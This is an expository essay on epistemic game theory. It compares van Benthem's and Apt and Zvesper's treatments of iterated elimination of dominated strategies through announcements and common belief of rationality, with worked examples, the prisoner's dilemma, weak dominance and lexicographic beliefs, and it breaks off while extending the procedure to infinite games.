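In van Benthem's definition of weak rationality, the alternatives are the strategies that still occur anywhere in the current model, including outside the player's cell. He mentions the version with all the original strategies only in a footnote. After c has gone, player 1 at (f, a) has to compare f with d, which is outside player 1's cell but still in the model, so f fails. Apt and Zvesper's local test, which removes nothing, keeps f because its alternatives all come from inside the cell.

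For strict dominance in a finite game, van Benthem's two versions give the same result. Suppose a removed strategy t strictly dominates s on the current restriction. Some strategy u strictly dominated t on an earlier, larger restriction, so u also does better than s against everything the opponents have left. If u has been removed too, the same argument gives a still better strategy. Because there are finitely many strategies, repeating the argument eventually leads to one that the player still has and that strictly dominates s. This is why Apt and Zvesper can say that their theorem, for global strict dominance and finite games, reduces to van Benthem's.

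Weak and strong rationality come apart when van Benthem changes some of the payoffs. Each cell here gives player 1's payoff first and player 2's second:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **d** | 2, 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **e** | 0, 0 | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **f** | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

No row or column strictly dominates another, so announcing weak rationality leaves all nine states. Row f comes close to dominating d, but both give a payoff of 1 against b. Row d is never a best response, because f is better against a and c, and e is better against b. Column c is never a best response for player 2, because a is better against d, and b is better against e and f. Announcing strong rationality once therefore removes both d and c and leaves four states. Column a was a best response only to d, so the second announcement removes it. The third removes f, because e is better against b, and leaves only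 (e, b).

The choice between the two announcements can therefore matter a great deal, at least if players compare only pure strategies. Van Benthem recalls Pearce's result that the difference disappears once players may also randomise, as it does in this game. If player 2 plays a with probability 0.4 and b with probability 0.6, the expected payoffs against the three rows are 1.2, 1.2 and 1.6, each more than the 1 from c. If player 1 plays e with probability 0.2 and f with probability 0.8, the expected payoffs against the three columns are 2.4, 1.6 and 1.8, compared with 2, 1 and 1 from d. With these mixtures allowed, strict dominance first removes c and d, and then a and f.

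The same game shows that the theorem needs an assumption about what the players know. *Dynamic Models of Rational Deliberation in Games* (Pacuit 2015) restates van Benthem's result for any epistemic model in which every profile occurs, which it calls a full model. Fullness is enough for announcements of optimality, but not for announcements of rationality at a state. Suppose that both players know the complete profile at each of the nine states. Then a player is rational, on the global test for strict dominance, only when playing a best response to the other's actual choice. Both players do so only at (e, b), so a single announcement of rationality leaves only that state, although iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies removes nothing.

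The journal published a correction to van Benthem's article later in the same year. Van Benthem's *Erratum* (2007) is 33 pages long, the same length as the original, which suggests that the journal reprinted the whole article. The publisher's page for the *Erratum* repeats the abstract and lists no individual corrections. The results above don't depend on the corrections, because readers can check the eliminations in both games by hand and Apt and Zvesper's proof does not rely on van Benthem's.

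### Who makes the announcements?

One objection is that the players of a normal-form game choose without communicating, so nobody makes these announcements. If the players could talk, they could also lie, or player 1 could simply say "d". Van Benthem admits the latter but finds it as uninteresting as solving a card game by showing everyone your hand, so he looks for general statements about rationality that name no particular strategy.

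Apt and Zvesper's fixed protocol rules out lying, but it does not explain why the players would hold a conversation. Van Benthem answers that his virtual conversation takes place in "reflection time", unlike puzzles in which people actually speak in turn. Van Benthem and Gheerbrant (2010), in *Game Solution, Epistemic Dynamics and Fixed-Point Logics*, interpret announcements the same way in games where players move one after another. They describe deliberation before play by people whose minds "proceed in harmony" and who do not need to communicate.

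Pacuit distinguishes three ways of understanding iterated elimination. It may be only an algorithm that a theorist uses to solve a game. Its rounds may correspond to levels of belief, so that player 1 drops f because player 1 believes that player 2 will not play c. Or it may follow the players' back-and-forth reasoning as they decide what to do. Pacuit takes van Benthem's theorem to make the third reading precise.

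One difficulty with that reading is that the players in the full model have already chosen. Suppose player 1 has chosen f. In the first round player 1 can truthfully claim to be weakly rational, because c is still possible and f is the best response to it. In the second round the claim is false, so player 1 cannot repeat it. The players can truthfully make every announcement only if the actual state is (d, a), in which case player 1 had chosen d before the reasoning began. The announcements then tell each player what the other has chosen, but do not influence either choice.

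Van Benthem concedes that his models may seem naive, since they give players knowledge of the action they are trying to choose. Zvesper goes further and finds it unclear what situation the full model represents at the start, when each player has decided on a strategy but apparently has no information about the others.

Zvesper fixes this by putting the decision at the end. In the initial model the states are still the profiles, but each player has a single cell containing all of them, so nobody knows even their own strategy. When the players can eliminate nothing more, each picks one of the remaining strategies and then rules out the states that don't fit that choice. In Bonanno's game, deliberation reduces the sixteen states to four, and the decision then divides those four into two rows for player 1 and two columns for player 2. The result is the standard knowledge model for the outcome,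 which now describes players who have finished deliberating.

This loses nothing mathematically. As long as a player's only cell contains every remaining state, G_P is G, so rationality and optimality coincide for any property, even a local one. Zvesper's version therefore seems the better account of deliberation, and van Benthem's full model more naturally describes players who have made up their minds.

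Van Benthem also sketches a procedure in which an announcement makes a state less plausible instead of deleting it. In his example, the players would come to believe that the outcome is (d, a) without permanently ruling out the other eight profiles. This suits deliberation better in one respect, because a player can be wrong about how the other reasons.

These versions describe a sequence of changes in belief. Pacuit says that the frameworks he discusses, including van Benthem's, do not model the players' practical reasoning. The result depends on the players' initial beliefs, the rule by which they revise them and what they commonly know about the process, so the assumption of harmony matters. In the three-by-three game, player 2 drops b only after player 1 has dropped f. If player 2 suspects that player 1 has not yet dropped f, b is still worth considering, because it gives a payoff of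 4 against f, while a gives only 1.

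## The prisoner's dilemma and common knowledge of rationality

Repeated announcements shrink a model until the players are rational in every remaining state. The older approach in epistemic game theory leaves the model unchanged and identifies the states in which rationality is common knowledge: all players are rational, all of them know this, all of them know that they all know it, and so on. Under some definitions of rationality, players in those states use only strategies that survive elimination, but under others, common knowledge of rationality excludes no strategies, even in a game as simple as the prisoner's dilemma.

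### Common knowledge and evident events

Let KE be the event that every player knows E:

KE = {ω : Pᵢ(ω) ⊆ E for every player i}.

KKE is the event that every player knows that every player knows E. An event E is common knowledge at ω if ω belongs to KE, KKE, KKKE and so on. Common belief has the same definition, except that the sets Pᵢ(ω) may leave out the actual state. Unlike common knowledge, a common belief can therefore be false. When it is true, Apt and Zvesper call it true common belief.

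A few levels of belief can fall well short of common belief. Bonanno gives the players in his five-state model these beliefs:

| State | Profile | Player 1 considers possible | Player 2 considers possible | Who is rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **w₁** | (B, e) | w₁ | w₁ | player 2 |
| **w₂** | (A, e) | w₂ | w₁ | both |
| **w₃** | (A, g) | w₂ | w₄ | both |
| **w₄** | (D, g) | w₅ | w₄ | both |
| **w₅** | (D, h) | w₅ | w₅ | player 1 |

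At w₃ both players are rational, and each believes that both are. But player 1 believes that the state is w₂, where player 2 would believe that it is w₁. At w₁ player 1 is irrational, because he plays B against e when A would give a higher payoff. So at w₃ player 1 does not believe that player 2 believes that both are rational. Player 2 plays g at w₃, which survives two rounds of elimination but not the third.

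Evident events let us establish common knowledge without checking infinitely many levels one at a time. An event F is evident if F ⊆ KF, meaning that everyone knows F whenever it occurs. Aumann (1976) showed that E is common knowledge at ω exactly when some evident event contains ω and lies inside E. Monderer and Samet (1989) similarly proved that E is common belief at ω exactly when ω lies in some evident event throughout which everyone believes E.

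In the standard knowledge model, where each player knows only their own strategy, the only non-empty evident event is the whole set of states. With two players, an evident event that contains one state must contain the entire row through it, and therefore every column that crosses that row. An event can therefore be common knowledge only if it is true in every state.

### Two tests in the prisoner's dilemma

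In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields a payoff of 4 instead of 3 against a player who cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 against one who defects. It strictly dominates cooperating, so eliminating strictly dominated strategies leaves only mutual defection, although both players prefer mutual cooperation.

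If Pᵢ(ω) = {ω} for both players in the standard model of this game, they always know the exact state. The rationality test at (cooperate, cooperate) therefore applies to the restriction ({cooperate}, {cooperate}), and its result depends on whether strict dominance is local or global. Apt and Zvesper use the standard model with this Pᵢ for games in general.

| State | Rational on the local test | Rational on the global test |
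|---|---|---|
| **(cooperate, cooperate)** | both | neither |
| **(cooperate, defect)** | both | player 2 |
| **(defect, cooperate)** | both | player 1 |
| **(defect, defect)** | both | both |

As in van Benthem's game, the local test compares each strategy only with itself, so both players are rational in every state. Their rationality is therefore common knowledge, but this rules out no strategies. Apt and Zvesper conclude that local strict dominance is not enough by itself to define rationality.

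Under the global test, both players are rational only at the state (defect, defect). At that state, neither player considers any other state possible, so the event containing only this state is evident, and rationality is common knowledge there.

In the standard knowledge model, both players are again rational only at (defect, defect), but there player 1 thinks that player 2 may be cooperating, which would be irrational. So rationality is not common knowledge in any state. Choosing rationally and knowing that the other player does so are separate assumptions. Rational choice alone is enough to produce mutual defection in this game, while in Bonanno's game the players also need several levels of belief about each other.

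Apt and Zvesper's global test judges all of a player's strategies against the same set of choices by the opponents, so it excludes reasoning in which a player expects an opponent's choice to depend on her own. One might object to this using an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which Ann believes that Bob will match whatever she does. She then expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so cooperating may be rational for her.

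### Monotonic properties and Tarski's theorem

The global test differs from the local one in a way that matters for every game. An optimality property φᵢ is monotonic if

G ⊆ G′ and φᵢ(sᵢ, G) together imply φᵢ(sᵢ, G′).

A rationality criterion is monotonic if a strategy that satisfies it in one restriction also satisfies it in every larger one. Local strict dominance is not monotonic, because cooperating is undominated in ({cooperate}, {cooperate}) but strictly dominated in the full game.

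Global strict dominance is monotonic. If sᵢ passes in G, then for each of player i's original strategies, the opponents have a choice in G against which sᵢ does at least as well, and they can still make that choice in G′. Global best response is also monotonic, because a belief that justifies a strategy in G is still available in G′ and the strategy is compared with the same alternatives. Global weak dominance is not monotonic, so the theorem about common belief does not apply to it.

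If all the players' properties are monotonic, so is the elimination operator T, which means that T(G) ⊆ T(G′) whenever G ⊆ G′. Apt and Zvesper can therefore use the fixpoint theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1955. It concerns monotonic operators on a complete lattice, an ordered set in which every collection of elements has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. The restrictions of a game, ordered by inclusion, form such a lattice. The theorem implies that the outcome of elimination is the largest restriction that T leaves unchanged, and that this outcome contains every restriction G with G ⊆ T(G).

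The condition G ⊆ T(G) means that every strategy in G passes its player's test in G. To see why such a G survives, note first that it lies inside the full game. If it lies inside Tᵏ, the restriction left after k rounds, then

G ⊆ T(G) ⊆ T(Tᵏ) = Tᵏ⁺¹,

so it survives the next round as well. The second inclusion uses monotonicity. Under the local test in the prisoner's dilemma, ({cooperate}, {cooperate}) satisfies G ⊆ T(G), yet the first round removes it.

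### What common belief of rationality implies

Let RAT be the event that every player is rational. Apt and Zvesper prove that if all the properties are monotonic, then wherever RAT is true and commonly believed, the players use only strategies that survive elimination. This holds in every belief model for the game, standard or not.

1. Suppose that RAT is true and common belief at ω. By Monderer and Samet's result, ω lies in some evident event F throughout which everyone believes RAT.
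2. Let E = F ∩ RAT, and take any state ω′ in E. Player i considers only states in F possible there, because F is evident, and only states in RAT, because player i believes RAT. So Pᵢ(ω′) ⊆ E.
3. Player i is rational at ω′, so σᵢ(ω′) passes the test in the restriction that Pᵢ(ω′) determines. That restriction lies inside G_E, the restriction that E determines. By monotonicity, σᵢ(ω′) also passes in G_E.
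4. Every strategy in G_E is one that its player uses somewhere in E. All of them therefore pass in G_E, which means that G_E ⊆ T(G_E). By Tarski's theorem G_E lies inside the outcome, and ω is one of the states in E.

The result for common knowledge follows immediately, because common knowledge is a special case of true common belief.

Bonanno proves a version for finite games by going through the rounds one at a time. Suppose rationality is common belief. Then in every state the players can reach through a chain of beliefs about beliefs, no one uses a strategy removed in the first round. Given this, no one in those states uses a strategy removed in the second round either, and so on. A proof using Tarski's theorem covers all the rounds at once, even when a game needs infinitely many.

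The theorem requires the common belief to be true. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma consider only (defect, defect) possible, whatever the actual state is. They commonly believe that both are rational, even at (cooperate, cooperate), where neither is. This can happen only because they are wrong about their own choices. In Bonanno's models, players always know their own strategy, so they are never wrong about their own rationality. Common belief is therefore enough, and Bonanno shows that assuming common knowledge instead would not exclude any more profiles.

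Apt and Zvesper also derive the theorem in a short proof system. The formula *rat* means that every player is rational, □ψ that every player believes ψ, and Oψ that every player's strategy is optimal in the restriction that ψ determines. The first axiom, *rat* → (□ψ → Oψ), connects the three. An axiom and a rule for largest fixpoints come from Dexter Kozen's 1983 work. In the derivation, χ stands for "*rat* is true and common belief". Common belief of *rat* implies □χ, so the first axiom gives χ → Oχ. The fixpoint rule then shows that everyone's strategy survives elimination, without referring to individual rounds. The derivation needs no further axioms about belief, so it doesn't matter whether players know what they believe. *Proof-theoretic Analysis of Rationality for Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets* (2010) points out that an earlier logical analysis of the argument had left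 the fixpoint reasoning outside the formal system.

### A standard model that reaches the bound

The theorem gives only an upper bound. In some models, such as the standard knowledge model of the prisoner's dilemma, rationality is not common knowledge at any state. To show that the players can use every strategy in the outcome, Apt and Zvesper use their standard model of the full game in which every player has the same two cells, F and its complement. They let F contain the profiles of the outcome.

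Suppose that every player has a strategy left in the outcome. At any state in F, the restriction that a player considers relevant is then the outcome itself. Every strategy in it passes the test, since otherwise another round would remove something, so everyone is rational throughout F. Everyone knows F whenever it occurs, so F is evident and rationality is common knowledge throughout F. If the properties are monotonic, the theorem excludes all other strategies, so the strategies that players use at states where rationality is common knowledge are exactly those in the outcome.

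In the prisoner's dilemma, F contains only (defect, defect). In Bonanno's game, F contains (A, e), (A, f), (B, e) and (B, f), and the other twelve profiles form the second cell. At (A, e), player 1 therefore considers all four profiles in F possible. Player 1 knows that everyone is rational but does not know whether they themselves are playing A or B.

We can repair this by splitting both cells according to each player's own strategy. At (A, e), player 1 then considers only (A, e) and (A, f) possible, and player 2 considers only (A, e) and (B, e) possible. F is still evident, since each new cell lies entirely inside or entirely outside it. But player 1's restriction at (A, e) changes from ({A, B}, {e, f}) to ({A}, {e, f}). A still passes the test if the result does not depend on which of the player's own strategies remain, which is the same condition that made announcements of rationality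 work. This condition always holds in the journal article, *The Role of Monotonicity*, because Apt and Zvesper test a strategy against all of the player's original strategies and use the player's beliefs only to restrict the opponents' strategies.

Bonanno splits the states the same way but uses only the profiles in F, which gives the standard knowledge model for the outcome. Repeated announcements end in the same model. Adding the other twelve profiles turns that model into a standard model of the whole game.

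### Equality without monotonicity

In their preprint *Common Beliefs and Public Announcements*, Apt and Zvesper say that some standard belief model gives exactly the outcome, even without monotonicity. However, the last step of their proof relies on the theorem for monotonic properties. The journal article claims only that every strategy in the outcome occurs where rationality is common knowledge. The two-cell argument proves this without monotonicity.

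The preprint's stronger claim is false for some properties. Let player 1 choose between U and D, and player 2 between L and R. Suppose player 1's test always accepts U and rejects D only in the full game, while player 2's test accepts everything. The outcome is ({U}, {L, R}).

- If player 1 is rational in every state, then rationality is common belief everywhere and D is not excluded.
- If player 1 is irrational in some state, then the set of states that player 1 considers possible there must include both U and D. Player 1 has the same beliefs throughout that set. So in one of the two states with U, player 1 thinks that they may be playing D irrationally, and rationality is not common belief there. At most one state with U remains, and either L or R is missing.

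No standard belief model of this game gives exactly the outcome.

With the journal article's tests, however, the two-cell model does give equality, even without monotonicity. If elimination removes anything, some strategy sᵢ fails in the first round, when the opponents still have all their strategies. The cell outside F contains sᵢ with every possible choice by the opponents. A player who uses sᵢ in that cell therefore faces the same comparison as in the first round, and is irrational. Nobody in the cell can rule out such a state, so nobody there knows that everyone is rational. Rationality is thus common knowledge only in F. The preprint's remark about monotonicity is correct for global properties, but this argument must replace the one given there.

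### From best responses to ordinary strict dominance

Game theorists usually define the elimination of strictly dominated strategies locally. This procedure is not monotonic, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Apt and Zvesper reach the procedure through a different assumption about rationality, namely that each player's strategy is a best response, among all the player's original strategies, to some choice by the opponents that the player considers possible.

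Let T_br be the operator that keeps the strategies that are best responses in this sense, T_sd the one for global strict dominance, and U_sd the one for local strict dominance. For every restriction G,

T_br(G) ⊆ T_sd(G) ⊆ U_sd(G).

The first inclusion holds because no strategy does better than a best response against the choice that justifies it. The second holds because if none of the original strategies strictly dominates sᵢ, then none of the remaining strategies does.

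It follows that T_br removes at least as much as U_sd over any number of rounds. Suppose that what T_br leaves after k rounds, X, lies inside what U_sd leaves, Y. Then

T_br(X) ⊆ T_br(Y) ⊆ U_sd(Y),

so the same is true after the next round. The first inclusion needs T_br to be monotonic, but nothing in the argument requires this of U_sd. Common knowledge that everyone plays a best response therefore implies that all strategies survive the usual elimination of strictly dominated ones. Local strict dominance fails as a definition of rationality, but it still works as a rule for removing strategies.

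The converse does not hold. In van Benthem's second three-by-three game, no pure strategy strictly dominates another, so removing strictly dominated strategies leaves all nine profiles. But common knowledge that both players choose best responses leaves only (e, b).

For finite games, Apt and Zvesper prove a similar result in which players may hold probabilistic beliefs and a mixed strategy may dominate a pure one. They use a version of Pearce's result that a strategy is a best response to some probability distribution over the opponents' combined choices exactly when no mixed strategy strictly dominates it. With three or more players, the opponents' choices may have to be correlated in this distribution.

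The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a game in which Ann chooses u or d, Bob chooses l or r, and Charles chooses x, y or z. Charles receives 3 from x if Ann plays u, 3 from z if she plays d, and 2 from y at (u, l) and (d, r). His other payoffs are 0. If he assigns probability one half to each of (u, l) and (d, r), y has an expected payoff of 2, compared with 1.5 for x or z. But if he treats Ann's and Bob's choices as independent, y is never a best response, because its expected payoff is at most twice the probability of Ann's more likely choice, while the better of x and z gives three times that probability.

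### Earlier and later versions of the theorem

The finite version of this result is so central that it is known, the encyclopedia reports, as the "fundamental theorem of epistemic game theory." Bernheim and Pearce started from the same idea in 1984, but they expressed players' recognition of each other's rationality by eliminating strategies rather than by modeling beliefs. According to Bonanno, the version for state-space models was implicit in work by Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel (1987), and Robert Stalnaker stated it explicitly in 1994.

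In between, Tan and Werlang (1988) gave the first proof that used type spaces. In a type space, each player has a set of possible types, and each type has a probability distribution over the other players' strategies and types. A type therefore specifies a player's beliefs about what the others will do, what they believe, and so on.

These earlier versions use probabilistic beliefs, whereas Bonanno's requires only the players' rankings of the outcomes. In 2007, Apt introduced the approach based on Tarski's theorem, after van Benthem had pointed out the importance of monotonicity for finite games. This approach extends the result to arbitrary strategy sets and allows different players to use different tests.

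Conversely, every finite game has a type space in which the strategies consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality are exactly those that survive elimination, but not every type space has this property. For example, if each player has only one type, and that type is certain of one particular choice by the other player, only one profile may fit the assumptions even when elimination leaves several.

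A richer type space does not always avoid the problem. Game theorists often said that any complete type structure, one that includes all possible beliefs about types, would give exactly the surviving strategies, but *Iterated dominance revisited* (Friedenberg and Keisler 2021) shows that this is false without certain topological conditions. The paper constructs a finite game and a complete type structure in which no state is consistent with rationality and common belief of rationality. This example does not contradict the upper bound, which holds trivially when there are no such states. It also does not affect Apt and Zvesper's two-cell model, which reaches the bound with only a few of the possible beliefs, chosen to fit the outcome of the particular game.

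## A game with a weakly dominated strategy

The theorem about common belief of rationality covers only monotonic tests. Weak dominance isn't monotonic even in its global form, and a game with four profiles is enough to show what goes wrong. Each cell gives player 1's payoff first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A strategy tᵢ weakly dominates sᵢ on a restriction G if

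pᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ pᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every s₋ᵢ in G₋ᵢ,

and the inequality is strict for at least one s₋ᵢ. So tᵢ never does worse than sᵢ and sometimes does better. Game theorists call a strategy admissible if no other strategy weakly dominates it.

Here U weakly dominates D, because both give player 1 a payoff of 1 against L, while U gives 1 and D gives 0 against R. For player 2, L strictly dominates R.

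On the restriction ({U, D}, {L}), U and D both give a payoff of 1, so D passes the test. D fails once R is put back, so the test is not monotonic.

### The order of announcements

Suppose both players start from the standard knowledge model and simultaneously announce that they are rational. At (D, L) and (D, R), player 1 considers both L and R possible, so D fails the rationality test. R fails the test for player 2, and only (U, L) remains. The theorem about announcements of rationality applies here because it requires the test to be global but does not require it to be monotonic. Apt and Zvesper note that in finite games, eliminating weakly dominated strategies has the same outcome whether the test is local or global. Announcing rationality in the global sense therefore gives the same outcome as the usual procedure.

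If player 2 is the first to announce being rational, the announcement removes R and leaves the states (U, L) and (D, L). Player 1 then knows that player 2 is playing L. D is as good as U against L, so player 1 can truthfully announce being rational in both states. This announcement removes neither state, so D survives. If player 1 goes first instead, the announcements remove D and then R, which again leaves (U, L).

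The order of elimination doesn't affect payoffs here, because every surviving profile gives both players 1. It would if we raised player 2's payoff at (D, L) from 1 to 2. The eliminations would be the same, but player 2 would do better if player 1 used D, which can happen only if player 2's dominated strategy is eliminated first.

In finite games, the outcome of iterated strict dominance does not depend on the order in which strategies are removed. For weak dominance, where the order can matter, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends removing all the weakly dominated strategies of all players in each round, as Apt and Zvesper's operator T does.

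### Common knowledge without elimination

We can also keep the model fixed and find the states where rationality is common knowledge. In the standard model where both players always know the exact state, player 1 gets 1 from D at (D, L) and would also get 1 from U. Player 2 gets 1 from L and would get 0 from R. Both are therefore rational on the global test. Neither considers any other state possible, so their rationality is common knowledge at (D, L), even though simultaneous elimination removes D.

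T leaves the restriction ({D}, {L}) unchanged, but the outcome of elimination is ({U}, {L}), which does not contain it. This could not happen if T were monotonic, because Tarski's theorem would then place every restriction that T leaves unchanged inside the outcome.

Some fixed models do exclude D. In the two-cell model from the prisoner's dilemma section, one cell contains only (U, L) and the other contains the remaining three profiles. A player 1 who uses D considers R possible and is therefore irrational, so rationality is common knowledge only at (U, L). But this result depends on the modeler's choice to make a player 1 who uses D unsure about R, which common knowledge of rationality doesn't require.

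Standard models therefore reproduce iterated weak dominance only because both players speak at the same time. Player 1 gives up D while R is still in the model, and nobody reconsiders D after R is removed. This describes the procedure correctly but doesn't justify it in terms of belief. To justify it, player 1 would need a reason to avoid D that still holds once player 1 expects player 2 to play L.

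### Caution and belief in rationality

In a finite game, a strategy is admissible, meaning that no pure or mixed strategy weakly dominates it, exactly when it is a best response to some probability distribution that gives every combination of the opponents' strategies a positive probability. If player 1 gives R a probability of ε, then U has an expected payoff of 1 and D has one of 1 − ε. Any positive ε therefore rules out D, but if ε is 0 then D is as good as U.

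A cautious player excludes nothing, so ε must be positive. But R is never rational for player 2, so a player 1 who is certain that player 2 is rational must set ε to 0. Player 1 therefore cannot be both cautious and certain that player 2 is rational.

Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, studied this conflict formally. In each state, a player's choice set contains every strategy that is admissible given what the opponent might choose. If it is common knowledge in our game that both players choose this way, player 2's choice set is {L} and player 1's is {U, D}. So common knowledge of admissibility differs from iterated elimination and need not limit players to their dominant strategies.

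In some games, it is not even possible for admissibility to be common knowledge in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses this example of Samuelson's:

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **d** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Eliminating weakly dominated strategies removes d and then r. But suppose admissibility is common knowledge. Then d is in player 1's choice set exactly when player 1 knows that player 2's choice set is {l}. Player 2's choice set is {l} exactly when player 2 knows that player 1's choice set is {u}.

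If d were in player 1's choice set at some state, player 2's choice set there would be {l}. Player 2 would then know that player 1's choice set was {u}, which contradicts the assumption that it contained d. So player 1's choice set is {u} in every state that the players consider possible, or think the other might consider possible, and so on. Player 2 knows this, so player 2's choice set is always {l}. But player 1 knows that too, so d should be in player 1's choice set after all.

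The contradiction disappears if a state specifies a single strategy for each player, as in Apt and Zvesper's models. If both players know that the state is (u, l), both are rational there and their rationality is common knowledge. One might therefore object that Samuelson asks too much by requiring the choice set to contain every admissible strategy. Samuelson replies that if player 1 leaves out an admissible strategy, something other than admissibility must explain why. In this example, player 2 would have to know how player 1 breaks the tie between u and d. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the requirement that players cannot know how the others break ties is called "privacy of tie-breaking". Samuelson's reply seems right if the aim is to find out what admissibility alone implies, but it doesn't show that the state (u, l) is impossible.

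### Lexicographic beliefs

Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008), in *Admissibility in Games*, resolve the conflict by letting a player treat a strategy as possible but infinitely unlikely. They replace the single probability distribution with a finite list of distributions, called a lexicographic probability system. The player compares strategies by their expected payoffs under the first distribution and uses each later distribution only to break ties that remain under the earlier ones.

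In our game, player 1's first distribution can give L probability 1, and the second can give R probability 1. The expected payoffs are then (1, 1) for U and (1, 0) for D. The first entries are equal and U has the larger second entry, so player 1 prefers U to D even while expecting L.

Since R can affect the choice, player 1 does not believe in the usual sense that player 2 is rational. Brandenburger and colleagues use a weaker notion, in which a player *assumes* an event if they consider it infinitely more likely than its complement. They also build caution into rationality, so a rational player rules nothing out and chooses the best strategy given their beliefs. Rationality and common assumption of rationality means that both players are rational, both assume the other is rational, both assume the other is rational and assumes this about them, and so on.

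Their models are type structures in which each type has a lexicographic belief about the opponent's strategy and type. They prove that the strategies consistent with rationality and common assumption of rationality always form what they call a self-admissible set. Such a set consists of some strategies for each player that meet three conditions:

- Each strategy is admissible in the whole game.
- Each strategy is also admissible when the opponent is limited to the strategies in the set.
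- If a mixture of a player's strategies always gives that player the same payoff as a strategy in the set, then the set contains every strategy in the mixture.

The third condition is necessary because if a strategy is rational for some type, then so is every strategy in a mixture equivalent to it, so an opponent who assumes rationality cannot treat those strategies as infinitely unlikely.

Conversely, for every self-admissible set there is a type structure that yields exactly that set. In our game the only non-empty one is ({U}, {L}), which agrees with simultaneous elimination. But a game can have several, and some may contain only strategies that elimination removes. These payoffs produce the same pattern as an example in their paper:

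| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **M** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Elimination removes M, then L, then U, and leaves (D, R). Yet ({U}, {L}) is also self-admissible. Suppose each player has only one type. Player 1 considers L infinitely more likely than R and plays U. Player 2 considers U most likely, M infinitely less likely and D less likely still. L and R tie against U, and L is better against M, so player 2 plays L. Player 2 assumes player 1 is rational, because U is the only rational choice for player 1's one type and player 2 ranks it first. This assumption still allows player 2 to rank one irrational choice, M, above another, D.

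A richer type structure prevents this. If we add a type of player 1 who expects R, D is rational for that type, while M is not rational for any type. A player 2 who assumes that player 1 is rational must now rank D above M, and so plays R. A player 1 who assumes that player 2 reasons this way plays D.

Brandenburger and colleagues generalize this argument to complete type structures, which they define as containing all the beliefs that rule nothing out and at least one that rules something out. They include such a belief because a player who considers everything possible should allow for an opponent who does not. If the players are rational and their assumptions about each other's rationality extend to m levels, the strategies they can play in a complete structure are exactly those that survive m + 1 rounds of eliminating weakly dominated strategies. In a finite game, finitely many levels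 therefore give the final outcome.

However, the full infinite sequence of assumptions is impossible in a complete structure under certain conditions. A player who rules nothing out must, for every level, allow for opponents who satisfy that level but not the next, and must consider each of these groups infinitely more likely than the group one level below. Ranking them all would take infinitely many places, but a lexicographic belief is a finite list.

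Barelli and Galanis (2010), in *Admissibility and Event-Rationality*, take this impossibility to suggest that iterated admissibility requires players to have prior knowledge about each other. That would make it a much stronger assumption than iterated strict dominance. They propose a different notion of rationality that uses ordinary type structures. Cubitt and Sugden instead propose a different procedure, which removes more strategies than iterated strict dominance while avoiding the conceptual problems of iterated weak dominance. The Stanford Encyclopedia now lists several ways to resolve the conflict besides lexicographic beliefs, which Apt and Zvesper had described as the only known epistemic foundation for weak dominance.

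### Revising beliefs instead of deleting states

Zvesper keeps the strategy profiles as states but changes what an announcement does to them, because deleting states can leave beliefs that do not support themselves. After the simultaneous announcements in our game, only (U, L) remains. Player 2 is then certain that player 1 will not play D, even though D would be rational for player 1 in the remaining model. Zvesper requires a "rational equilibrium" of beliefs, in which players rule out an opponent's strategy only if it would be irrational for that opponent.

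To do this, Zvesper ranks the states by plausibility. A player believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible states but keeps the others as fallbacks. A strategy is lexicographically rational if it passes the player's test on the most plausible states, on those together with the next most plausible ones, and so on until all the states are included. A "soft" announcement moves the states where it is true above those where it is false, and otherwise leaves the ranking unchanged.

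In this game, all four states are equally plausible at first. The players announce that they are lexicographically rational, which moves (U, L) above the other three. D would still tie with U if the test included only (U, L), but it fails when the test includes all four states, because player 2 plays R in some of them. Player 1 therefore believes that player 2 will play L and still has a reason to avoid D, so the beliefs are now self-supporting.

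Two levels of plausibility are not always enough. In another of Zvesper's games, player 1 receives these payoffs:

| Player 1 | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **W** | 1 | −1 |
| **M** | 0 | 1 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 |

Player 2 receives these:

| Player 2 | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **W** | 0 | 0 |
| **M** | 1 | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | 1 |

Elimination removes D, then R, then M, and leaves (W, L). L and R tie for player 2 against W. If player 2 next considers all three rows at once, R is still not weakly dominated, because it does better than L against D. Ruling out R requires an intermediate plausibility level that contains W and M but not D, on which L weakly dominates R. Repeated soft announcements create this level because they make the states with D less plausible in the first round and those with M less plausible only in the third.

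Soft announcements also remove the dependence on order in our original game. Suppose player 2 speaks first and makes the two states with L the most plausible. U and D tie on those states, but D fails once the test includes R. Player 1 can then announce U, and (U, L) becomes the most plausible state, just as it does when both players speak at the same time. Zvesper presents this approach mainly through definitions and examples and proves no general theorem about it.

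## Games with infinitely many strategies

In an infinite game, unlike a finite one, strategies can be removed in each of the rounds 1, 2, 3 and so on, and another strategy can become removable only after all of those rounds. Apt and Zvesper therefore number the rounds with ordinals, which continue beyond the whole numbers into the infinite.

### Counting past the finite rounds

The ordinals start with 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first one after all of these is ω₀ (the subscript distinguishes it from a state ω), followed by ω₀ + 1, ω₀ + 2 and so on. It is a limit ordinal, meaning no ordinal comes immediately before ω₀.

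H(α) denotes the restriction left after round α, and Hᵢ(α) denotes player i's part of it. Round α + 1 applies T once to H(α), as before. If β is a limit ordinal, Hᵢ(β) is the intersection of Hᵢ(α) over all α < β.

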